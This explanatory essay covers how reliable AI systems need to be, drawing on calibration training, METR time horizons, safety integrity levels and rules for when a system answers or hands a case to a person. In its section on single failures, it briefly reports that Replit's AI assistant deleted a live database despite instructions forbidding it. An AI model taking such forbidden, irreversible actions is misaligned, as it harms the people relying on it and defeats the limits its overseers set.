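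A model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p. A model therefore gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because it avoids the Brier penalty but earns a reward of zero.

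Log loss would not work in place of the Brier penalty. If the model's stated confidence equaled its probability p of being correct, its expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A wrong answer with zero confidence would get a reward of 0, so the model would do better to answer hard questions incorrectly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The third row of the table shows an alternative, in which a second model of the same size learned to predict whether the first model's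 answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, rated by a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions. The paper says ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for datasets other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE, presumably because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already high. However, the resulting confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.50, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from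 wrong ones.

Discrimination improved moderately. On HotpotQA, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.21, while a model that always reported 62 percent confidence would have scored about 0.235. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the new reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model also had an ECE of 0.10 but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

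Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. This fits with *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), which questions how much stated confidence depends on written reasoning. Its experiments masked increasing portions of two vision-language models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. Confidence fell slightly as more of the text was masked, then rose again once all of it was.

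### The figures a model never tries

Two papers from September 2026 suggest limits to this kind of training. In the first, Wang and colleagues examined the confidence levels that models give before the training begins. They asked three open reasoning models for ten responses to each of a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses came with confidence below 50 percent, and the confidence levels clustered on the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

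Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so it rarely reinforces a confidence figure that the model rarely states. Suppose a model answers one kind of question correctly 30 percent of the time, but reports 95 percent confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 30 percent in the other. The lower figure earns a much better reward, but the average push towards it is proportional to how often it comes up. If the model used the two figures equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

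In practice, confidence fell too little as problems got harder. After training with the Brier penalty, one model's success rate was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

The remedy is a preparatory stage that gets the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each training question, the researchers sampled 50 replies and recorded the share that were right. They gave each reply a target confidence halfway between that share and 100 percent if it was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right reply got a target of 80 percent and each wrong one 30 percent, so the average target still matched the 60 percent that were right. The model then learned from equal numbers of replies at every target level. It learned confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right ones,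 so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of general questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
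| Preparatory stage, then the same reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

These results, from a different team and a newer model, largely confirm what Damani and colleagues found. The Brier penalty improved calibration on both kinds of question, and the right-or-wrong reward again worsened calibration outside the training subject. The preparatory stage improved calibration further, and it also improved four other methods that reward calibrated confidence.

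The table fits less well with Wang and colleagues' claim that the Brier penalty alone fails to improve discrimination. They base this on measurements taken during training, where AUROC stayed flat while ECE fell. On the final tests, though, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 in mathematics. Clustered confidence figures seem to slow the learning without stopping it.

### What a model learns about its own errors

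The other paper, *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), examines what the trained confidence is based on. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The training used a probe and a small set of added weights rather than reinforcement learning, so the results apply only indirectly to Damani and colleagues' method. It worked well by the usual standard, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained probe, on topics left out of the training.

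The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which measures how strongly its probabilities concentrate on a single option. Accuracy and consistency usually go together, but a model that is reliably wrong has high consistency and low accuracy. For example, if it puts 97 percent on one wrong option and 1 percent on each of the other three, its accuracy is 1 percent and its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

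On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions from specialties left out of the training, its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The model's confidence on these medical questions never fell below 25 percent, the accuracy expected from random guessing, even on questions where the model chose the same wrong option nearly every time.

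The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested models on other subjects. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy in arithmetic, but in science and medicine it tracked the consistency of their answers. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its track record on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, and elsewhere relies on how consistent its own answers are.

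This may explain why Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other sets. They note that calibration error often remains high outside the training subject, and that the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An operator who wants a model to recognize its errors in drug doses, for example, probably has to include questions about drug doses in the training.

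Yax and colleagues tested only small models on questions that need no written reasoning, and a larger model that checks its work might catch more of its errors. But a model that always wrongly answers "Canberra" when asked where the Australian parliament met in 1920 could still be nearly certain of that answer after this training, unless the training included similar questions.

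## What a rise from 95 to 99 percent accuracy changes

A system whose accuracy rises from 95 to 99 percent makes a fifth as many errors, but its owner may be no closer to letting it run unsupervised. How much the rise matters depends on how often the system acts, how harmful an error is and who would catch it.

### Many tasks and long chains

An assistant that does 50 tasks a day would fail this often:

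| Accuracy | Average time between failures | Days without a failure | Failures in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | less than half a day (2.5 failures daily) | 8% | 913 |
| 99% | 2 days | 61% | 183 |
| 99.9% | 20 days | 95% | 18 |
| 99.99% | 200 days | 99.5% | 2 |

Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent cuts the days on which the user runs into a failure from 92 in 100 to about 40. A user will probably keep an assistant that mislabels a photo every other day, but won't keep one that pays the wrong bill that often.

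The rise matters more when a job consists of steps that all have to succeed. If failures are independent, a job with twenty steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time will succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, the job succeeds 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, it succeeds 98 percent of the time. So the rise from 95 to 99 percent turns a job that usually fails into one that usually works. But for the whole job to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step has to succeed 99.95 percent of the time.

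Failures often aren't independent. In a VentureBeat guest post, engineer Nikhil Mungel warns that shared faults, such as a login service going down, will be the main cause of failure unless developers protect against them. If such an outage were the only cause of failure and always stopped all twenty steps together, the job would succeed 95 percent of the time instead of 36 percent. But the outage would also stop every other job using the same service.

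An agent may also notice a failed step and try again. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of failures and the agent then gets one more attempt, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step now fails 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2 percent of the time, and the twenty-step job succeeds 79 percent of the time. That is nearly as good as raising the accuracy of each step to 99 percent without any checks. This calculation overestimates the success rate, though, because a model that has failed a step once is more likely than usual to fail it again.

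### Alarms for rare events

Accuracy can also be misleading when a system is meant to detect something rare. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag fraudulent payments, and 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The program's sensitivity is the share of frauds it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest payments it lets through. The table gives the results.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Frauds flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
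|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent would cut the alarms the bank's investigators have to check from 590 to 198, and the missed frauds from five to one. But if the bank blocked a card at every alarm, half of the customers affected would still be innocent. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so a 1 percent error rate among them produces as many false alarms as the frauds produce real ones.

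These figures depend heavily on how common fraud is. If 1 payment in 10 were fraudulent, the share of correct alarms would rise from 68 to 92 percent. If 1 in 1,000 were, it would rise from 2 to only 9 percent. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences. If 1 payment in 100 were fraudulent, a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

### Errors that nobody flags

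Raising a program's accuracy at reading scanned invoices from 95 to 99 percent cuts the errors in 1,000 invoices from 50 to 10. But if the program's confidence doesn't indicate which invoices it misread, a clerk who wants to find every error still has to check all 1,000, and each error found takes 100 checks on average instead of 20.

Checking saves time only if an uncaught error wastes more time than the checks needed to find it. If a check takes one minute, the break-even loss per error is 20 minutes at 95 percent accuracy, 100 minutes at 99 percent and 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, at 99.99 percent. The rise from 95 to 99 percent therefore lets the office stop checking if an error wastes between 20 and 100 minutes. If an error wastes less than that, the office had no reason to check even at 95 percent, and if it wastes more, the office still has to check at 99 percent.

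People also find it harder to stay alert for something that rarely happens, which could cancel much of the gain. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a clerk catches 90 percent of a program's errors when one invoice in 20 is wrong, but only 60 percent when one in 100 is. Raising the program's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent then cuts its errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 invoices, but the number the clerk misses falls only from 5 to 4.

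METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, similarly argues in a January note on the limits of its own measurements that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify. METR adds that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each failure will take more work to fix. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying answers.

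### The length of task an agent can do reliably

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so an operator who wants higher reliability has to assign shorter ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared agents' success on software tasks with the time skilled people need for the same work. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter. The data were too limited to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

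Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that fills in the missing figures. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. The 50 percent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T is the 50 percent horizon, then:

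Length of task at success rate p = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

This gives about a third of T at 80 percent, 1/13.5 of it at 95 percent and 1/69 at 99 percent. For the same reason, a chain of 69 steps succeeds half the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the length by about ten. An operator who wants 99 percent reliability instead of 95 therefore has to assign tasks about a fifth as long or wait for a better agent. The wait is about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues found.

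Ord's model predicts that horizons drop by a factor of 3.1 between 50 and 80 percent, but Kwa and colleagues observed a larger drop, by a factor of four to six. Hamilton (2026) noted that in many other fields risk changes over time, as people's risk of dying does with age, and so doubted that the failure rate is constant. He fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. It was below 1 for every model tested and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37, which suggests that someone who gets through the start of a task rarely fails later.

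METR itself uses a logistic curve, on which an agent succeeds at rate p on tasks of length T × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent whose 50 percent horizon, T, is two hours.

| Curve | 80% success | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 39 minutes | 9 minutes | 104 seconds |
| Weibull with a shape of 0.6 | 18 minutes | 94 seconds | 6 seconds |
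| Logistic, with the 80 percent horizon a fifth of the 50 percent one | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 35 seconds |

The results differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent and about 17 at 99 percent. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, so goodness of fit can't yet settle which one to use. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He notes that the 99 percent horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the logistic figure, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

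### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

Hamilton and Ord read the curves as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 percent chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 10 percent chance. In the first minute, the average failure rate is 5.5 percent. By the thirtieth, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average rate among the remaining attempts is about 1.5 percent, even though the rate within each task has stayed constant.

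Zhao's remedy uses repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises. None of Zhao's main tests on METR's data gave evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the tests pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models. Results from the newer release were mixed and depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long people would take. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which these data can't confirm.

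Whatever produces the fitted curve, the factor of 69 still does not apply, because the curve describes how success varies over METR's mixture of tasks, and that success falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate. The explanation does change how an operator can reduce the risk. Shorter tasks are safer if the risk builds up during a task, but if tasks differ in difficulty, the operator gains more by choosing the right ones.

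There is good evidence that success rates differ from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. An operator who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could do much better than the average of about 50 percent suggests. How much better is unclear, because METR makes only about six attempts at each task, and an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would have more than a half chance of succeeding on all six.

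Shortening tasks may also help less than expected. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, a two-minute task would be about fifteen times less likely to fail than a half-hour one, at least where failures are already rare. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. These were separate tasks, not pieces of longer ones, so dividing a task might still help.

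Agents sometimes fail even tasks that should be trivial. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) tested how much such failures matter by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. Anyone who needs 99 percent reliability has to worry about these occasional failures, and the curve fits them poorly.

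METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. In its January note, it estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, so every model's measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes progress towards dependable systems as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work". Each nine cuts failures tenfold, so the rise from 95 to 99 percent, which cuts them fivefold, is about 0.7 of a nine. Getting from 99 to 99.99 percent takes two more. If that holds, a team that starts at 95 percent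 and needs 99.99 still has about three quarters of the work left when it reaches 99.

This is one engineer's rule of thumb, drawn mostly from driving, and no measurement backs it. Similarly, in Ord's original model for agents, each added nine takes the same amount of time, about two years at a seven-month doubling. But that result depends on assuming steady progress. A fault in one shared component might cause most of a system's failures, and fixing it could add a nine in an afternoon.

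Karpathy applies the rule where failure has serious consequences, and makes an exception for casual programming with AI. Engineers in dangerous industries set explicit limits on failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A system that made one decision a second would meet that target only if at most one decision in 3.6 trillion led to catastrophe.

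The standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. It ranks them by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that only have to act occasionally, these are the permitted average chances of a dangerous failure when the function has to act:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
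| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Failure rates of 5 percent and 1 percent both fall within SIL 1, the least demanding level, so the rise in accuracy doesn't change the system's level. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure rate of less than 1 in 100,000, but that figure is the lower limit of the SIL 4 range. Functions that operate continuously have hourly limits instead, and for them SIL 4 allows between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million.

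These targets don't translate directly into an accuracy score, because they count dangerous failures, while an accuracy score counts every wrong answer, including harmless ones. Engineers also rarely meet them with a single very reliable part. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, they fail together once in 10,000. Two copies of the same language model wouldn't give that protection, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

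### The case for 99 percent

The calculations so far compare a system with perfection, but its owner may be choosing between the system and a person, who also makes mistakes. METR's March note mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. If that is right, raising a system's accuracy on such tasks from 95 to 99 percent takes it from failing five to ten times as often as people to failing about as often as they do.

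*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies this idea to whole tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the people METR hired, instead of using a fixed success rate. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

The comparison is very sensitive to how good the people are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes a sensitivity analysis in which the figure for Claude 4.5 Opus would be 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. According to METR's January note, the people it hired often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The estimated date at which models match people changes less, from early to late 2026. But a horizon estimate that can fall from hundreds of thousands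 of years to half an hour does not justify removing a supervisor.

Another difficulty is that people can be extremely reliable when it matters. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) notes that the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Vance contrasts this with text-generation models that a research group had trained to be about 99.997 percent reliable, or one failure in about 33,000 outputs.

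People fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 times but kill someone only once in 10 billion driving decisions, mostly because the two figures count different things. Drivers often make errors, but they notice and correct many of them, other drivers make room, and the car protects its passengers in a crash. Vance compares the rate of fatal outcomes among people with the rate of all failures in a model, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is also a guess, as Vance says. The essay is more convincing about testing. The death rate per mile is a fair standard for any self-driving system, however many decisions the system makes, and a benchmark score of 99 percent doesn't show whether the system meets it.

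Many failures also do little harm. When a program that suggests titles for photographs gets one wrong, it wastes a few seconds, and the user might have been content with 95 percent accuracy. Requiring higher accuracy for such work would delay something useful for no good reason.

### What decides whether 99 percent is enough

The opposing arguments mostly concern different jobs. A rough formula puts them on the same scale:

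Daily loss = tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × cost of each

The table applies it to three jobs that come up 50 times a day. The costs and the share of errors caught are invented.

| Job | Errors caught in time | Cost of a missed error | Daily loss at 95% | Daily loss at 99% | Daily loss at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming photographs | none | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds | under 1 second |
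| Drafting letters that someone reads before sending | 90% | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Paying bills | none | 10 hours | 25 hours | 5 hours | 3 minutes |

For the photographs, 95 percent was already good enough. For the letters, the reader cuts the loss tenfold, more than the rise in accuracy does. For the bills, even 99 percent is far too low if nobody checks. But if the bank allowed a day to recall a mistaken payment, and the customer could spot and undo the mistake in ten minutes, the loss at 99 percent would fall from five hours to five minutes, a larger reduction than raising accuracy to 99.9 percent would bring.

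The formula doesn't work when a single failure is unacceptable, because an average hides the risk. Rabanser and colleagues mention the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent could still have an excellent average. Their separate safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are. But a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, which seems far too little for a deleted database.

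When harm is irreversible, what matters is the chance that it ever happens. An assistant that does 50 tasks a day at 99.99 percent reliability has an 84 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. If every failure were disastrous, keeping the yearly risk to 1 percent would mean failing less than once in 1.8 million tasks. Developers would find that rate very hard to reach and even harder to prove. It is usually easier to bar the system from irreversible actions or require a person's approval for each one.

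## When a system should answer and when it should hand over to a person

A system should hand a case to a person when the hand-over costs less than the error it might prevent, weighted by how likely that error is. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the rule for pattern-recognition systems. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, an error costs L and a hand-over costs H. Answering costs (1 − p) × L on average, so it is cheaper than handing over when:

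(1 − p) × L < H, or p > 1 − H/L

The table shows the resulting threshold when a hand-over costs 10.

| Cost of an error | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | no threshold: always answer |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

The costs can be measured in money or minutes, because only their ratio matters. The threshold is equivalent to t in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which one error would cancel 999 right answers at a threshold of 99.9 percent.

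The cost of an error and the cost of handing over can both differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a separate hand-over cost for each case, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) allows for errors of unequal cost by comparing the expected loss from the best answer with the cost of handing over. If misreading an invoice loses the whole sum, an office that accepts an expected loss of 10 per invoice could accept 90 percent confidence on an invoice for 100 but would need 99.9 percent on one for 10,000.

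The simple formula assumes that the person is always right. If the person gets the case wrong with probability q, handing over costs H + q × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − q − H/L. With an error cost of 10,000 and a person who is wrong once in 200 cases, the threshold drops from 99.9 to 99.4 percent. Here q is the person's error rate on the cases the system hands over, which may be harder than average.

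### Why a threshold of 99.9 percent is hard to apply

Many chat models state their confidence almost entirely in steps of 5 percent, which leaves no figure between 95 and 100. With a threshold of 99.9 percent, only answers given at 100 would pass. If the model rounds an accurate estimate to the nearest 5, "100" covers everything from 97.5 percent up. An answer that is 97.5 percent likely to be right has an expected error cost of 250, which is 25 times the cost of a hand-over.

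The operator could measure how often answers with a stated confidence of 100 are right, but that wouldn't restore the lost detail. If 99.7 percent were right, the cheapest policy would be to hand them all over, even any that were almost certain to be right. If the model never stated 100, the system would hand over everything from the start.

A finer scale helps only if the probabilities are correct. If a system reports 99.95 percent on answers that are right 99 percent of the time, the expected cost of errors is 100 per answer instead of 5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and hand-overs when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of case, which had advantages in classifying remote-sensing images. An office whose program is overconfident about handwritten invoices could set a higher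 threshold for them.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is novel. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, and a good confidence figure will be low. An invoice whose layout was absent from the training data is novel, and the program might read the wrong box with high confidence. Catching such an invoice may take a separate check of how closely it resembles those in the training data.

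### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold raises coverage (the share of cases answered) and usually selective risk (the error rate among those cases). The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats this curve as the full performance profile of a system that can abstain.

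Suppose two systems each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The first system's confidence figures separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, while the second system's are unrelated to whether it is right.

| Cases answered | Errors, good discrimination | Selective risk | Errors, no discrimination | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| 900 | 10 | 1.1% | 45 | 5% |
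| 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 35 | 5% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 25 | 5% |

Both systems are 95 percent accurate, and at 70 percent coverage both hand over 300 of the 1,000 cases, but the first system's answers contain one error and the second's contain 35. A perfect ranking would put all 50 errors last, so a system could answer 950 cases without a mistake.

If handing over a case costs 10 and an error costs 10,000, the second system would cost 353,000 at this coverage and the first would cost 13,000. Having an infallible person handle all 1,000 cases would cost less than either, at 10,000, because the first system's error rate of one in 700 is above the break-even rate of one in 1,000. Answering only 500 cases would reduce the first system's cost to 5,000, but 500 cases are far too few to confirm such a low error rate.

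A system can have a selective risk below 0.1 percent and still answer cases it should have handed over, because selective risk is an average and the threshold applies to each case. Suppose a system answers 950 cases with a 99.99 percent chance of being right and another 50 with a 98.5 percent chance. It will make 0.85 errors on average in 1,000 cases, a selective risk of 0.085 percent. But the 50 doubtful cases account for 0.75 of those errors, at an expected cost of 7,500, and handing those cases over would cost only 500.

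Many operators can't estimate the cost of an error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the policy without that estimate. The operator can fix the highest acceptable error rate on the cases the system answers (selective risk) and maximize the share of cases it answers (coverage), or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. A bank with a limit on mistaken payments would use the first method, while an office whose staff can check 300 cases a day would use the second.

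Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the hand-over rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 94 to 96 percent hands another 20 cases to a person. If the system's probabilities are right, it would have got about one of those 20 wrong. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the error rate without any labelled answers, but if the system is overconfident, the calculated rate will be too low.

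Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called AURC, which is lower for better systems. AURC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it doesn't change if every confidence score is far too high but the ranking stays the same.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how well it would work to use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. The score depends on both the ranking and the size of the confidence figures. It applies the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which penalizes a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), and averages the results over all thresholds t from 0 to 1 because users differ in how much error they tolerate.

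A model with stated confidence s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold up to s, so its average score across all thresholds is s. A wrong answer is penalized at those same thresholds, and its average score is s + ln(1 − s).

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
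| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 |

If a model states confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule. A model that always states zero confidence never answers and scores 0, so a negative score means users would have been better off, on average, with no answers.

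Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on medical exam questions, competition mathematics and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on the medical questions and below zero on SimpleQA. Two of the models had nearly the same results on SimpleQA by the usual measures.

| SimpleQA | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
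| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100 percent. This hardly affects the expected calibration error (ECE), where a wrong answer at 99.9 percent counts about the same as one at 95, but it makes a large difference to BAS.

Asking Llama for its three most likely answers with a probability for each, and taking the top one, raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting its confidence with isotonic regression on separate labelled questions raised the score to 0.02. A model that is right 19.4 percent of the time would also score about 0.02 by stating 19.4 percent for every answer. The correction therefore made the confidence figures harmless, but still not much use for choosing which answers to accept.

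*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS for AI agents, points out that a single failure at near-certain confidence can dominate the score. Log loss has the same weakness. Researchers have to lower any confidence of exactly 100 percent slightly before scoring it, and how much they lower it matters a lot, because a wrong answer loses 3.6 points at 99 percent confidence and 5.9 at 99.9 percent.

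The score also gives almost no credit for justified near-certainty. Raising the confidence of a right answer from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds only 0.0009 points, although it could determine whether a system with a threshold of 99.95 percent answers. Wu and colleagues allow the thresholds to be weighted differently in safety-critical uses. An operator who knows the loss from each error and each hand-over would do better still to derive the threshold from those losses and calculate the total loss at that threshold.

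Models don't reliably apply such a threshold themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty stated in the prompt for wrong answers and let each model choose whether to answer. Stated confidence stayed flat, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models didn't abstain enough as the penalty rose, and their average score fell below zero on two sets of very difficult questions.

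This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence closely predicts whether a model will send its answer to a user, because a model might use the same cut-off however serious an error would be. An operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the confidence figure with the threshold.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to answer "I don't know" to some questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares this with putting a threshold on a confidence score outside the model. The comparison used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

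A fair comparison must hold coverage fixed. One model might answer 5 percent of questions and get 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each trained model's coverage, set the rival system's threshold to give the same coverage, and compared the selective risks.

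They then separated two ways that training might reduce a model's errors, by improving the answers themselves or by improving the choice of which to withhold. Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before training. After training, it answers 700 and declines 300. It would previously have got 240 of the declined questions wrong, and better answers remove another 50 errors. That leaves 400 − 240 − 50 = 110 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 15.7 percent. A threshold that withheld equally well but left the other answers unchanged would leave 160 errors, or 22.9 percent.

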